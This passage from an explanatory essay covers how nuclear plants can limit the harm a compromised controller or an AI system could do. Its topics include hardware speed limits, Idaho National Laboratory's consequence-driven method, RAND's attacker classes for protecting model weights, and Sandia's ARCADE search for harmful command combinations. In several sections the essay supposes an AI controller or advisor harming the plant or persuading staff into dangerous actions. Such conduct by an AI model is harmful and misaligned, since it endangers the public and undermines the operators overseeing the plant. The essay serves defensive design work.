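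The paper concluded that these measures would delay harm but not prevent it, so the drums still needed a second-tier analysis of access. This is a discouraging result for a method that starts from physical limits, though the design was at an early stage and the paper contains no calculation of how much time the measures would gain.

### A motor that cannot go faster

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows what a speed limit can achieve. A controller raises a reactor's power by pulling control rods out of the core. Engineers measure the resulting push to the chain reaction in units called dollars and cents. If pulling the rods adds one dollar while the reactor is running steadily, its power can multiply within a fraction of a second, too fast for machinery to stop.

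Suppose each millimetre of rod travel adds 0.1 cents of reactivity. Gearing limits the motor to 2 millimetres a second, whatever speed signal the controller sends, so one rod adds 0.2 cents a second and takes 500 seconds to add a dollar. The table compares this motor with one that could move at 100 millimetres a second. It ignores fuel heating, which would normally slow the rise.

| Top speed | Time for one rod to add a dollar | Time for ten rods together |
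|---|---|---|
| 2 mm/s | 500 s | 50 s |
| 100 mm/s | 10 s | 1 s |

Suppose a separate shutdown system needs 3 seconds to detect the rise in power and drop its rods into the core. It is too late only when ten fast motors move together. With the geared motors, it has a wide margin against any sequence of commands, and the engineer can state that margin without knowing whether the commands come from a person or an AI model.

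The limit has to be built into the hardware. If the plant used fast motors and relied on software to hold them to 2 millimetres a second, anyone who could rewrite the software could bring about the case in the bottom row of the table. A voltage regulator with digital settings could have the same flaw.

A speed limit also works only if something else stops the rods in time. With a mechanical stop that let each rod travel only another 300 millimetres, one rod could never add more than 30 cents. Ten rods could still add three dollars, so the engineer must consider all the rods together or design the power supply to drive only one motor at a time.

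### Starting from the worst event

Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering, a method from Idaho National Laboratory, starts from the assumption that a skilled and determined attacker who targets a network will get into it. The laboratory designed the method for critical infrastructure in general, and *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) describes its use in protecting electricity, water and gas supplies.

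As set out in Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Phase 1* (2023), the work has four phases and may go round more than once. Applied to the invented reactor with two cooling pumps, it might go like this:

1. **Consequence prioritisation.** The team chooses the events that would do the most harm, such as the loss of both pumps for a day.
2. **System-of-systems analysis.** It traces everything the pumps depend on, including the switchboard, the controllers, the contractor who updates them and the documents that describe them.
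3. **Consequence-based targeting.** It takes the attacker's side and works out how to stop both pumps, and what access and information that would require.
4. **Mitigations and protections.** It changes the plant or its procedures so that the attack fails.

In the third phase, the team might find that an attacker could reach both controllers through a contractor's laptop. Banning the laptop would block that route, but a better attacker might find another. A third pump that starts when a float drops, with no computer in its circuit, would protect against the event itself, whichever route the attacker took. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* calls such changes deterministic because they limit the harm by design instead of making it less likely.

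Sandia's analysts work forwards from the controls to the harm. The Idaho method starts with the harm and works backwards, which suits an old plant with thousands of devices because the team can ignore most of them. But it finds only the causes of events the team has chosen, and people who have run a plant for years may not choose an event that has never happened.

### Several limits instead of none

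AI companies face a similar problem in protecting their models, and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have proposed keeping limits on the attacker but stating several of them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues consider how to stop the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that a developer produces by training it and that a thief would need to run a copy. They define five classes of attacker by the resources behind one operation:

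| Class | Attackers | People and time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

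Five security levels correspond to the five classes of attacker. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the researchers identified 38 distinct attack methods and estimated which classes could use each one.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scheme to the know-how behind AI models, some of which an employee could give away in a short conversation. It identifies 44 ways to attack and again has five levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the highest level into requirements for data centres. It defines that level as security that "could plausibly thwart" the top class of attacker, a more cautious aim than a plant's duty to defeat its DBT.

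Defining several levels of attacker ability has an advantage over the single level in a DBT. A company can state that it expects to stop a crime syndicate but not a major state, and a government can then see where its help is needed. An engineer at a nuclear plant would learn much more from a threat described as "class 3" than from one described as "a cyber attack".

The levels still work only if an attacker's resources are a fair guide to its ability. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly powerful. If a model let ten people do the work of a hundred, a class 3 group would become as dangerous as a class 4 group without hiring anyone. RAND could redraw the classes, but it would have to keep doing so as the models improved. An AI system inside a plant is even harder to place in the table, because it has no budget and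 does not need to break in.

AI companies still have good reason to keep attacker levels. Model weights are information, and once a thief has a complete copy, no slow motor or thick wall can limit the harm. Physical limits can only delay the theft. For example, a link limited to one megabit per second would take about 93 days to send a one-terabyte file. The harm a reactor can do depends on heat and moving parts, so its designers have more opportunities to protect it without assuming a limit on the attacker's ability.

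### Sequences missing from the list

The requirement to check every sequence in *R* may be impossible to meet. A plant's control system can take many actions, and some are harmful only in combination. If it has 100 possible actions, an attacker can choose five of them in 75,287,520 ways, as Hahn (2026) points out in *ARCADE & Tier 1 Analysis*. That figure does not account for order or timing. A computer that could simulate all 4,950 pairs in two days would need about 83 years to simulate every set of five.

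Sandia is developing software called ARCADE to search for the dangerous combinations. Engineers enter the mechanical limits of each valve and pump and the plant's safe operating limits, and the software then sends harmful commands to a simulated reactor. It can eventually test four kinds:

- a command that the plant does not need
- the absence of a command that it does need
- a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order
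- a command that lasts too long or stops too soon

*ARCADE Analysis Methods & Validation Pathway* (Hahn, Beauchaine and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot on Asherah, an open-source simulator of a large pressurised-water reactor. A small server tested every pair of unneeded commands in about 48 hours. In one run, commands to a single pump and a turbine bypass valve raised the average reactor temperature to 680 kelvin, 100 kelvin above the safe limit. Across all the runs, the reactor coolant pumps and the pressuriser, which controls the reactor's pressure, contributed most to dangerous conditions in the core. The pressuriser's heaters, however, contributed little, so an operator could spend less on protecting them.

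The search led the team to add a cheap rupture disc, a plate that bursts only at high pressure, because an attacker could do harm by opening the pressuriser's relief valve. With the disc in place, opening the valve did nothing unless the pressure was too high. The disc blocked the attack when the team tested it in the simulator.

But the software cannot try everything, so it follows up the combinations that seem most promising. Hahn lists proving that the search is complete as future work. Until that proof exists, the attacker's ability still matters, because a plant that designers have checked only by sampling is safe only from attackers who search no better than they did. A capable AI model might search much better. Another limitation is that Asherah is not based exactly on any real plant.

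The simulator could also lack the physics that makes an action dangerous. In 2007, US government engineers wrecked a large diesel generator in Idaho by opening and closing its circuit breakers out of step with the grid. Breakers exist partly to protect generators, so a designer might well have listed "open breaker" as a safe action.

The best reply is to rely where possible on arguments that cover whole groups of sequences. The heat calculation applies to any combination of pump commands, so it needs no search, and neither does a mechanical stop on a control rod. Searches like Sandia's are better suited to finding places that need such a barrier than to proving that a plant without one is safe.

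### Reach through people

Staff may follow an AI system's advice, so an account of what the system can affect has to include whatever they would do on that advice. A false alarm from the system might lead a technician to close a valve, and a maintenance plan it wrote might schedule both pumps for repair on the same day.

This is a serious objection to plans to keep AI safe by letting it only advise. Training staff to be sceptical helps, but how much it helps depends on how persuasive the system is, and that ability also has no known maximum. Independent information is more dependable. For example, a technician who can read a simple gauge beside the pump that is not connected to any network does not have to trust the screen.

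Physical limits still work when an attacker deceives staff. The geared motor is just as slow when a deceived operator turns the switch, and a rupture disc bursts at its set pressure whatever staff have been told. Persuasion is most dangerous where staff can remove the limits, for example by fitting a different motor or bypassing a shutdown system. Operators could require a second person to approve that kind of work using information that the AI system had not supplied, since two people who depend on the same system provide little more protection than one.

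### Changes during maintenance

Maintenance can extend a system's reach without adding any connection. Years after engineers have calculated that reach, a supplier may replace the slow geared motor with a faster one that has digital speed control. The new motor might be cheaper, more reliable and easier to maintain, and the people installing it may not realise that the old motor's slow speed was a security measure.

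Section 73.110 requires operators to evaluate changes in advance only for assets they have identified as needing protection from cyber-attack. A gearbox might not be on that list because it has no computer. The guide addresses this by recommending that operators also record and monitor the physical features their analysis relies on. However, operators do not have to follow the guide, so putting that duty in the rule would be safer.

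Equipment that contains no computer can still depend on one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the example of a digital calibration tool that somebody has tampered with before delivery. Staff use it to adjust an analogue protection system, which then responds at the wrong level. Engineers would have to treat the tool as part of the control system, even though it is in storage for most of the year.

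Keeping this record up to date is tedious, but nuclear plants already do this kind of work for safety. It is also easier than keeping a DBT up to date, because an operator can inspect its own motors and controls when they change, but it has no control over when other companies improve their AI models.

### Plants that already exist

Limiting an attacker's reach is much cheaper during design than after a plant is built. Maccarone and colleagues expect designers to complete the first tier while they are deciding the plant's main features, when they can change the size of a motor at little cost. The operator of an existing plant would have to buy the new motor, show that it was safe and wait for a refuelling shutdown to install it.

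Some limits would not suit an existing plant, whatever they cost. Sandia's team warned that the rupture disc might not meet a plant's operating needs. At some pressurised-water reactors, for instance, staff are ready to open the relief valve in an emergency to lower the pressure so they can pump in more water. A disc that stopped an attacker from opening the valve would also stop the staff. Designers of any physical limit have to check that it does not prevent an action that staff might need to take in an accident.

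Large reactors also cannot pass the heat test, because no alteration will make a 3,000 MW core lose its heat through the vessel wall. They will always need water and some means of moving it. Their operators can ensure that one set of pumps works without the main control system, but they then need guards and a DBT to protect those pumps from people with explosives.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft issued with the 2026 proposed rule, would let existing plants with older types of licence choose to follow section 73.110. Operators that have spent years meeting section 73.54 may see little reason to start a new analysis. The best time to do one would be before installing an AI controller, when the operator has to decide on the controller's connections anyway and can still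 refuse any that would let it do serious harm.
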